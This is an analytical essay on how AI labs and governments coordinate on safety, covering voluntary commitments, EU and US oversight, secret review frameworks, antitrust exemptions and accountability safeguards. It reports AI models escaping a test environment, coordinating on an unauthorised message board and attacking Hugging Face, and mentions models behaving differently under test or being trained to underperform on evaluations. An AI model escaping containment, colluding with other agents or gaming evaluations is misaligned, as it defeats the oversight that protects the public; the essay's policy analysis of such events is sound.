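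The lab's promise illustrates both results. With 30% turnover, the lab would gain 10 by breaking its promise and lose future dealings worth 3.4. A law that imposed an expected fine of 7 would not deter the lab by itself, but it would bring the total loss to 10.4, which is just enough. If nobody leaves and the law instead guarantees the lab 1.2 a year in benefits from official testing, whether or not it kept its promise, the lab risks only 0.8 a year by breaking it. That is worth 7.2, less than the gain of 10, so the lab breaks a promise it would have kept without the law. A law therefore supports the informal understanding if it penalises a breach, but may undermine it if it only reduces the lab's losses from one.

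In *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, Poppo and Zenger (2002) looked for these effects by surveying managers whose companies bought computer services from outside suppliers. Managers tended to combine detailed contracts with close cooperation, and dealings went better when they used both. This is only moderate evidence that contracts and cooperation strengthen each other, because managers may put more effort of every kind into their most important suppliers. It does count against the common worry that asking for written terms insults the other side and spoils a good relationship.

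### Regulators as each other's enforcers

An international AI agreement might depend on officials in different countries holding each other to it. Slaughter was hopeful about such networks, but Pierre-Hugues Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, is much less so. He accepts that regulators are good at sharing information and experience. But he argues that they answer to their own governments, and that friendly relations among officials are not enough when a common rule would burden one country more than another, or when each could gain by quietly ignoring it. The networks generally lack the power to inspect or punish their members.

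The 1988 bank capital rules, one of the best-known achievements of such a network, fit Verdier's argument fairly well. American and British regulators first agreed on a standard between themselves. Other countries then had a strong reason to join that had little to do with friendship, because their banks might have to meet the standard in London and New York anyway.

In 2002 IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, created an agreement under which a regulator investigating fraud can ask a foreign counterpart for bank records, trading records and the names of an account's real owners. The agreement isn't legally binding, but before a regulator can join, other members check that its national law lets it obtain these records and send them abroad. Some countries changed their laws so that their regulators could join. More than 120 regulators now belong.

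The admission test partly replaces personal acquaintance. An investigator in Toronto can expect help from an agency where she knows nobody, because others have already checked that it is able to help. The arrangement also fits Verdier's theory, because the regulators' interests mostly align. Each may need a favour from another next year, and the person who made a request will know if it is refused.

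AI institutes could adopt a similar test, but the American and British ones would probably fail it today, since neither can compel a lab to hand over anything. The test would also be harder to apply where interests conflict. A government may be glad to help catch a fraudster abroad, but less willing to report that its own leading lab has broken a safety rule and should delay a launch.

### The promises of 2023 to the White House

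In 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nobody set up a way to check whether they kept these promises.

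Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check compliance using public evidence up to the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. Companies met 53% of these on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

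Companies did best on promises that also suited them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. The average score for protecting model weights, which customers can't see, was about 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Some companies may protect their weights well but keep quiet about how, which is sensible up to a point.

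The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association through which leading AI companies cooperate on safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This fits the idea that companies that deal with each other regularly feel more bound by their promises. But these six also develop some of the most advanced models and attract the most scrutiny. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signers, who also scored well, already operated in ways that fitted the promises. Wealth doesn't explain the gap, since Nvidia scored only 50% and Apple scored lowest.

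Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because each had signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. Weekly phone calls from an engineer at another company to an official would not have earned that company credit, so the scores do not measure how much information passed informally.

Some promises were also too vague to break. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any released at the time, so a company that stayed behind its rivals could say that the promises never applied to it. The September version fixed this by covering models more powerful than the signer's own best, but other promises were still vague. A promise to "empower" safety teams, for example, could mean almost anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilling them. That would help a company's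 critics and also officials who know the company well, since they cannot hold it to a promise that they and the company understand differently.

### Early access for Britain

In June 2023, after meeting the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic at Downing Street, Rishi Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. That November, at the Bletchley summit, leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing models before release.

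By early 2024 the two sides disagreed about what this meant. Companies wanted to know which tests the British institute would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a problem. In April, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark of Anthropic said pre-release testing was a good idea but very hard to carry out. Meta, which had not joined the June promise, objected to dealing with separate tests in every country.

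This is hard to call a clear breach. "Early or priority access" does not specify how early, and the "or" lets a company offer priority access after release instead. The leaders' good relations had produced an announcement, but nobody had settled the details that testers and engineers needed. The testers and engineers might have been better able than the leaders to write the promise.

Access soon improved. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and OpenAI held weekly meetings with British testers in 2025. The improvement outlasted Sunak, who had obtained the promise and lost office in July 2024. That fits the third row of the table, in which successors take over an understanding. The institute kept many of the people who dealt with the labs, and by then it had a better idea of what to ask for.

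But the testing had also become more useful to both sides, because the institute's staff had become good at finding flaws that the labs wanted to fix. The labs may have kept the promise better because it benefited them, whether or not they felt bound by it. In the terms of the worked example, the benefits of keeping it had risen above 2 a year.

### Europe's friendly year

The European Union planned from the start to follow cooperation with penalties. Its AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta did not sign. The Commission's AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, so company staff and officials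 have a regular reason to talk.

The European Commission promised that for one year from 2 August 2025, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith and would help them comply. From 2 August 2026, the Commission would enforce the law with fines. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe, recalls the supervision before that date as "very cooperative".

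This arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, except that everyone knew in advance when persuasion would give way to stronger measures. A company could be frank about its problems during the year and still expect those measures if it had not fixed the problems by the end.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies that had talked to the office therefore avoided this second kind of request. If many of them still published no summary, the contact gave them more time, but if they all published one, the talks probably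 achieved their purpose.

A harder test had already begun in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Benifei may not have known everything AI Office staff had heard in private. But if the complaint was accurate, a year of cooperation had not led OpenAI, a signatory, to warn officials before it told the public.

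Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. In October the Commission sent both companies questions about them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it later asked for more detail, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed as a result. By December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both, which might begin that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked questions and was assessing the answers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

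The companies may argue that the law does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the law begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Nobody seems to have settled this question during the friendly year, perhaps because they didn't expect a model to get out of the test environment.

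If the proceedings go ahead, they will be some evidence that regular contact does not stop officials from acting against a company. That evidence would be fairly weak, because the incidents were so widely known that officials could hardly ignore them. A breach known only to the AI Office would be a better test of its independence.

Politics may also affect the outcome more than any official's friendships do. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that, shortly before the fining powers began, President Trump threatened the EU over an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

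### The September 2026 accord

The White House accord that six companies signed in September relies much more on goodwill. President Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the outside auditors or what standards they should use (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

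For two months there was little sign of how anybody would follow up. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, but the companies had no deadlines until the task force met them on 3 December. They now have deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards. Each company must also announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

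These dates make some breaches much easier to see. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has announced its plan. It will be harder to tell whether the plan is any good, or whether the company's internal standards exist in practice. The auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's four main commitments don't require the company to show those reports to the government or the other signers.

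The companies can't easily police each other, though they have the expertise and an obvious interest in exposing a rival they catch cutting corners. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 showed that a company may report another's weakness even when it has invested billions in that company. But several signers have had incidents of their own, so each may prefer not to report the others' failings. Officials would also have trouble telling a sincere accusation from an attempt to delay a competitor.

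The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may build relationships among their safety staff. They could also use the meetings to agree on standards that all of them already meet. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who still regards Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic has an incentive to please him by complying, but only if it thinks compliance would change his mind.

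### Noticing, proving and punishing a breach

Holding a party to an agreement involves noticing a breach, proving it and punishing it, and different people can do each task. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied how countries have broken agreements on dangerous technologies in *Governing dual-use technologies*, and their cases show how unevenly these tasks can be divided.

| Case | How it came to light | What confirmed it | What followed |
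|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's secret nuclear work | An exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002 | International inspections | UN sanctions, then a deal in 2015 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors | The treaty had no inspections | No penalty under the treaty |
| Russia's halt to nuclear inspections, 2022 | Russia refused inspections openly | The refusal itself | The United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas |
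| OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it | EU questions, still under way in December 2026 | Possible EU proceedings |

Informal ties are most useful for detecting breaches. In two of the four cases, people with inside knowledge exposed the breach, and a friend in government gives such a person someone to tell before she is desperate enough to defect. A lab engineer who learns that her company has skipped a promised test might mention it to a tester she trusts long before she would write to a newspaper. As the Soviet case shows, this works only if someone who knows can speak safely. People without friends in government can use the confidential whistleblower channel and public complaints tool that the EU has added, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

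A tester usually cannot offer what a friend told him in confidence as proof, because repeating it would expose her. But he can use it to decide which records to request or which part of a model to test, if he has the right to do either. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself, though its strictest rules depend largely on what companies declare about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers urged the EU to develop the ability to verify those declarations.

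Testing a model may not settle the question either. Evaluations cannot currently certify that a model is safe (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). A model that answers difficult biology questions might be unable to help a novice make a weapon, and small changes in the wording of test questions can affect the results a lot. If a lab promises to release only safe models, the lab and the government could therefore be unable to agree on whether it has broken its word, however well they get on.

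Promises about countable things are easier to check. Most of the proposed treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Computation is an imperfect guide to danger, but whether a lab has exceeded a limit is a factual question, and its use of chips and electricity leaves evidence. A promise of two weeks' access is also easy to check, because the testers know which day they received the model.

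Regular contact can also settle disputes before either side needs to prove anything. Under START I, the American–Soviet treaty on nuclear arsenals, a commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts met privately several times a year, decided by consensus, and resolved disagreements about compliance. Its successor under the New START treaty had a similar design, but Russia stopped attending after October 2021 and later suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. The commission's members could resolve misunderstandings about missiles, but they had no way to keep their governments in the treaty.

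Personal ties are weakest when a broken promise has to be punished, partly because people are reluctant to hurt a friend. The worked example assumed that testers would end their dealings with a lab that broke its promise, but an institute that did so would also lose access to the lab's next model. That access may matter more to the institute than the institute's reports matter to the lab. If the lab's managers expect the institute to forgive them, they no longer have 18 at stake and can take the 10 at little risk.

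A smaller punishment may be more believable because carrying it out would do the institute less harm. For instance, the institute could announce on its website that a lab had promised two weeks' access and given three days. Macaulay's salesmen had a similar power when they shared gossip with some customers and kept it from others, but an announcement also reaches people outside the network. The institute would have to commit in advance to publishing every such case. Otherwise its staff would face an awkward phone call each time, and the lab would have good reason to think it could talk them out of publishing.

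## Who is shut out of private coordination, and what rules could limit the harm?

Private coordination on AI safety mostly shuts out smaller AI companies, outside researchers, legislators and the public. In the United States, the largest developers know the rules under which the government reviews advanced models, but almost nobody else does. Several safeguards could limit the harm without ending private contact. The most useful would probably require officials to record their decisions but leave engineers free to talk.

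### A rulebook for invited companies

On 4 August 2026, White House staff briefed a small group of companies on the voluntary review framework that President Trump had ordered in June. The group included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Only companies that took part would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and nothing in the June order required officials to publish them. The day before the briefing, a White House official had told reporters that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

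Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appeared to fall outside the framework, but their developers were unsure whether they could submit one anyway.

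*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. This could weaken the framework, because its review is voluntary and depends on companies choosing to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worried that companies without a briefing would know too little about the framework to opt in.

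Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said outsiders could not judge whether the government's tests were any good or see who had shaped them. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that outside evaluators trying to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could not find out whether the government tested for that kind of failure.

Most legislators had not seen the framework either. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, warning that a "black-box" process might drive customers to Chinese models. Democrats were still pressing for the text in October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Members of Congress were therefore drafting AI laws without having read the rules the executive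 branch was already using.

In September, 28 organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants stricter rules, and the R Street Institute, which usually wants fewer. R Street's Adam Thierer called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

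### What the government withheld

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued four federal agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It said it wanted only the framework's text, the names of participants and how officials chose who got early access, not classified tests or thresholds. The government refused on 30 October, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

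| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on cybersecurity information, confidential advice within government |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
| 28 messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

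The government said it withheld the 28 messages because the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. The labs' existing business ties therefore seem to matter a lot in how partners are chosen, though outsiders can't check whether officials also add names of their own. A hospital or water company that buys nothing from a leading lab may have little chance of early access, however badly it needs to fix its software.

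Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. A developer who knew the questions in the government's hacking test could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. Spies could use a published list of partners to choose whom to hack to get an unreleased model. But a hacker would gain little from knowing how a company applies for review, how long the review takes or whether anyone hears an appeal. The 28 organisations accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, and the five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary.

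The government replied that it could not separate out any part that was safe to release. That is hard to believe, especially since officials had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. The national security exemption covers only classified information, so either officials classified some of the framework later or the August description was wrong. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

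### How knowing a rule helps a company

Private knowledge of a rule can be worth a lot to a company even if the rule treats everyone equally. In a made-up example, two labs finish equally good models on the same day, and each model will sell well for 90 days before a better one replaces it. One lab has read the framework and submitted its model 30 days early, so it can launch immediately. The other spends 15 days finding out what reviewers want and then 30 days in review. It loses half of its 90 days, although neither lab has broken a rule or asked for a favour.

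The review is voluntary, so the second lab could skip it. But Nolan reports a fear among open-source developers that customers will prefer models they see as "government-approved". If that happens, skipping the review could hurt the lab more than the delay would.

Tom Chavez, a technology founder and investor, made a similar argument under oath in support of the lawsuit. He wrote that his companies had operated under demanding privacy laws but could read those laws and plan for them. Some of the companies he co-founded exist because published rules gave other businesses a problem to solve, and nobody can build a product that helps customers comply with a secret rule. Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, adds that start-ups "do not have government-relations departments or seats at undisclosed tables".

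Chavez has investments at stake, and he describes his own experience instead of measuring how much investment the secrecy has prevented. Also, if the framework does leave out open-weight models, their makers face fewer obstacles than the leaders do and might catch up faster. The secrecy probably still favours the companies that officials briefed, but nobody knows by how much.

### When the labs talk to each other

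Officials can also be shut out when labs talk among themselves. On 15 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety.

Such talks may conflict with antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Two engineers who warn each other about a new kind of attack face little legal risk, but three companies that agree to hold back their best models for three months face much more, because cartels also raise prices by withholding products together.

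Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver for safety work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a narrow one, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. They may have been thinking of different activities, since Amodei had just called for the leading labs to slow down. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

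Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. He thought the companies were asking for barriers against new competitors, which "sure sounds like moat digging".

An agreement that slows down only the companies that sign it would be a poor way to keep competitors out, because everyone else gets time to catch up. Ferguson's suspicion makes more sense if the signers later persuade the government to apply their standard to the whole industry. For example, a rule that every lab must have 50 full-time safety testers would be a small expense for Google but impossible for a start-up with 40 employees to meet. The leading companies might also welcome a joint pause because it would save them the expense of racing each other, whether or not it made anyone safer.

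### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption in July 2026. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information in good faith about AI security risks, including theft of models by foreign rivals, help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over an AI system. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the deployment of a high-risk model if they gave written notice first, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

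The bill would still prohibit price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption. According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, a company facing an antitrust suit would have to show that it had probably acted in good faith and only for security.

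These limits answer much of Ferguson's objection. The exemption would protect an agreement to delay deploying a model, but it may not cover the agreement the labs want most, which is to slow down the training of new models.

The written notice is a good safeguard, but PolicyRisk notes that the Justice Department would have to keep the notices out of public records. A start-up that depended on a delayed model might then never learn that its suppliers had agreed to the delay. Once the delay ended, the department could publish a short summary, which would reveal little of use to an attacker.

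Supporters also expect the bill to make companies talk more. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Google endorsed the bill too, which is consistent with both Ferguson's suspicion and a sincere wish to share warnings.

The exemption's progress is unclear. NDTV Profit reported on 15 September, citing one unnamed source, that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured the exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, but the word "sought" in the headline suggests that it may not have stayed in. Congress does not seem to have passed the exemption by early December.

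### Published records of meetings

If officials published whom they met and what they discussed, excluded companies and researchers would at least know which arguments they had to answer. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone and broadcasting companies, already has a similar requirement. For most pending rules, anyone who privately lobbies its staff must file a public summary, usually within two working days, and competitors can file a reply. A list of only names and dates would be much less useful, because it wouldn't show what anyone asked for.

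People can avoid such records fairly easily. After the Obama White House began publishing its visitor logs, lobbyists told The New York Times that officials were meeting them at a coffee shop across the street. Andy Jassy warned Scott Bessent about Anthropic's model by phone, so a log that covered only meetings would not have included the call.

Publication also has a drawback for the companies. A rival who saw that OpenAI's engineers had visited government testers four times in a week could guess that a launch was near. Officials could avoid this by publishing the entries after the launch. Excluded companies would then learn about a particular test too late to influence it, but there is rarely a good reason to delay entries about general rules.

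### Cooling-off periods and recusal

A cooling-off period limits what former officials may do for a new employer, so it mainly addresses leniency towards companies that officials hope to join. The earlier evidence from the SEC suggests that these limits make officials stricter. But federal employees gave up pay to avoid them, which suggests that the limits would also deter some recruits.

Because AI labs pay so much more than government does, banning researchers from working for any lab for a year after they leave the institute would probably keep some of the best from joining. A ban on contacting the institute about their new employer's models would be a much smaller burden, and would stop former testers from asking old colleagues for favours.

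When people move from a company into government, recusal keeps them out of decisions about their former employer. US ethics rules generally call for one year of recusal. The study of SEC accountants suggests that this is too short, since the accountants' leniency began to fade only after three to five years.

A five-year recusal would be difficult for a small testing institute that hires from half a dozen labs, because it might have to exclude the only person who understands a model's design. The institute could instead let that person explain the model and look for flaws, while a colleague who had never worked at the lab that built it graded the flaws and wrote the report. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, but it would take few resources to try.

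### Rotation of inspectors

American nuclear plants normally have at least two government inspectors working on site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long capped an inspector's time at one plant, generally at seven years. The cap is meant to guard against the sympathy inspectors can develop for people they see every day. There is little evidence that it works, because the commission applies it everywhere, which leaves no similar plants without it for comparison.

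Rotating inspectors more often would not have changed the decision to delay an inspection at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, because senior staff away from the plant made it. In late 2001 the commission's staff drafted an order to shut the reactor by 31 December and inspect it for cracks, but then agreed to let it run until February. Workers later discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had agreed to the delay largely to save the owner money.

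Rotation also ends useful relationships. The lab in the earlier example kept its promise to testers only if the yearly chance of losing the understanding stayed below about 7%. If every tester moves after seven years, about 14% move each year, which is above that limit. But if good handovers preserve four in five of these understandings, the yearly loss falls to about 3% and the lab keeps its promise. Testing institutes already lose people quickly, so they probably need better handovers more than forced rotation.

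### An outside party in the room

A company and an official find it harder to ignore a problem together when an outsider can see the same information. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is an encouraging example. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to examine it. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report and about six weeks after the incident.

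But OpenAI chose these investigators and could choose others next time. An outside group that relies on invitations has the same reason to stay on good terms with a lab as a government testing institute does. A law can reduce that dependence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An earlier draft included outside audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

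Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference that both large developers and safety advocates supported outside auditing. The developers' support is a little less reassuring if they expect to choose and pay the auditors. Giving outsiders access also adds another way for secrets to leak, so labs will want to limit what they see, and some of those limits will be reasonable.

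### Separate people for conversations and penalties

Officials who persuade a company to admit a problem should not also have to punish the company for it. In the earlier calculation, a company has more reason to comply when friendly officials detect breaches and more distant officials set the penalty, as long as the friendly officials report what they find.

Lehane's comparison with the airlines is useful because American aviation divides these jobs. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, pays for the system but does not learn who made the ordinary reports. It generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days. NASA has collected well over a million reports. Nobody knows how many people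 would have reported to the FAA instead, but the FAA itself thought NASA would receive more.

The American and British AI institutes are well placed to do the same, because they cannot fine anyone. The administration's reported plan to move three senior officials from the American centre to the White House would make this harder. Engineers may speak less freely to testers whose supervisors help decide whether a model stays on the market.

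Separating testers from the people who decide on penalties also has a drawback, since those people may know less about the technology, as the cabinet secretaries did in the June dispute. A rule could require them to read the testers' written assessment before deciding and to explain in writing if they reject it.

### Written reports beside personal ones

A written reporting route lets a company with no contacts in government raise a safety concern, and gives the accused company a specific claim to answer. Ten members of Congress from both parties wrote in September 2026 that the country could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". The FRONTIER Act would make safety incident reports compulsory, but it had not become law by early December.

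A duty to report helps only with problems a company has noticed. The same members pointed out that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Written reports are also slow, so people should still be able to phone first in an emergency and send the report within a few days.

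### Protection for employees who report dangers

Companies do not always want to report what their employees know, and most employees have no friend in government to tell. A protected reporting channel, like the one the EU has added, gives those employees a way to report it themselves.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees who speak up are valuable and that they suffer for it. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than the financial regulator did. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change. Employees exposed a much larger share of cases in health care, where the law often lets them claim part of the money the government recovers.

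In AI, the problem became widely known in 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their shares. OpenAI dropped the practice. California has since passed a law that bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The law also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to one sponsor's office, the FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal ones, so its final wording could strengthen or remove protections like these.

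A reporting channel like this costs less than most of the other safeguards, but it needs officials who can tell a serious report from a grudge or a misunderstanding, and in AI those are mostly people who have worked at a lab. The official who reads a report about OpenAI may be a former OpenAI employee, so the person reporting should be able to ask for a different official.

### Frankness and the record

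Nearly all of these safeguards involve the same trade-off. If officials record a conversation, others can hold the speakers to account for it, but the speakers may say less. Suppose an engineer suspects, from one strange result she can't explain, that a new model behaves differently when it recognises a test. She might tell a tester over coffee, but if the conversation could later turn up in a lawsuit, her company's lawyers will probably advise her to wait until she is sure.

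The best evidence on how publishing records changes private discussion comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993 the committee that sets interest rates agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after five years. Most members had not known that transcripts existed, so researchers could compare how they spoke before and after. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that newer members conformed more but also came better prepared, and judged that the better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

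The loss of frankness could be larger in AI than in central banking, because central bankers had to make a decision at their meeting, whereas an engineer can decide not to call. A reasonable compromise is to leave exploratory technical conversations unrecorded, but to require a record once they affect a decision. If an engineer's remark leads the tester to run another test, the institute would record the test, its result and any delay that followed, but not the remark. Officials would also publish the general rules they apply, with the sensitive parts removed.

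Under this compromise, people could still make the real decision in an unrecorded conversation and write down a better reason afterwards. An outside party with the right to question both sides might catch some of these cases. Even so, the compromise would be a clear improvement on the present American arrangement, in which the government keeps secret both its conversations with the labs and the resulting rule.
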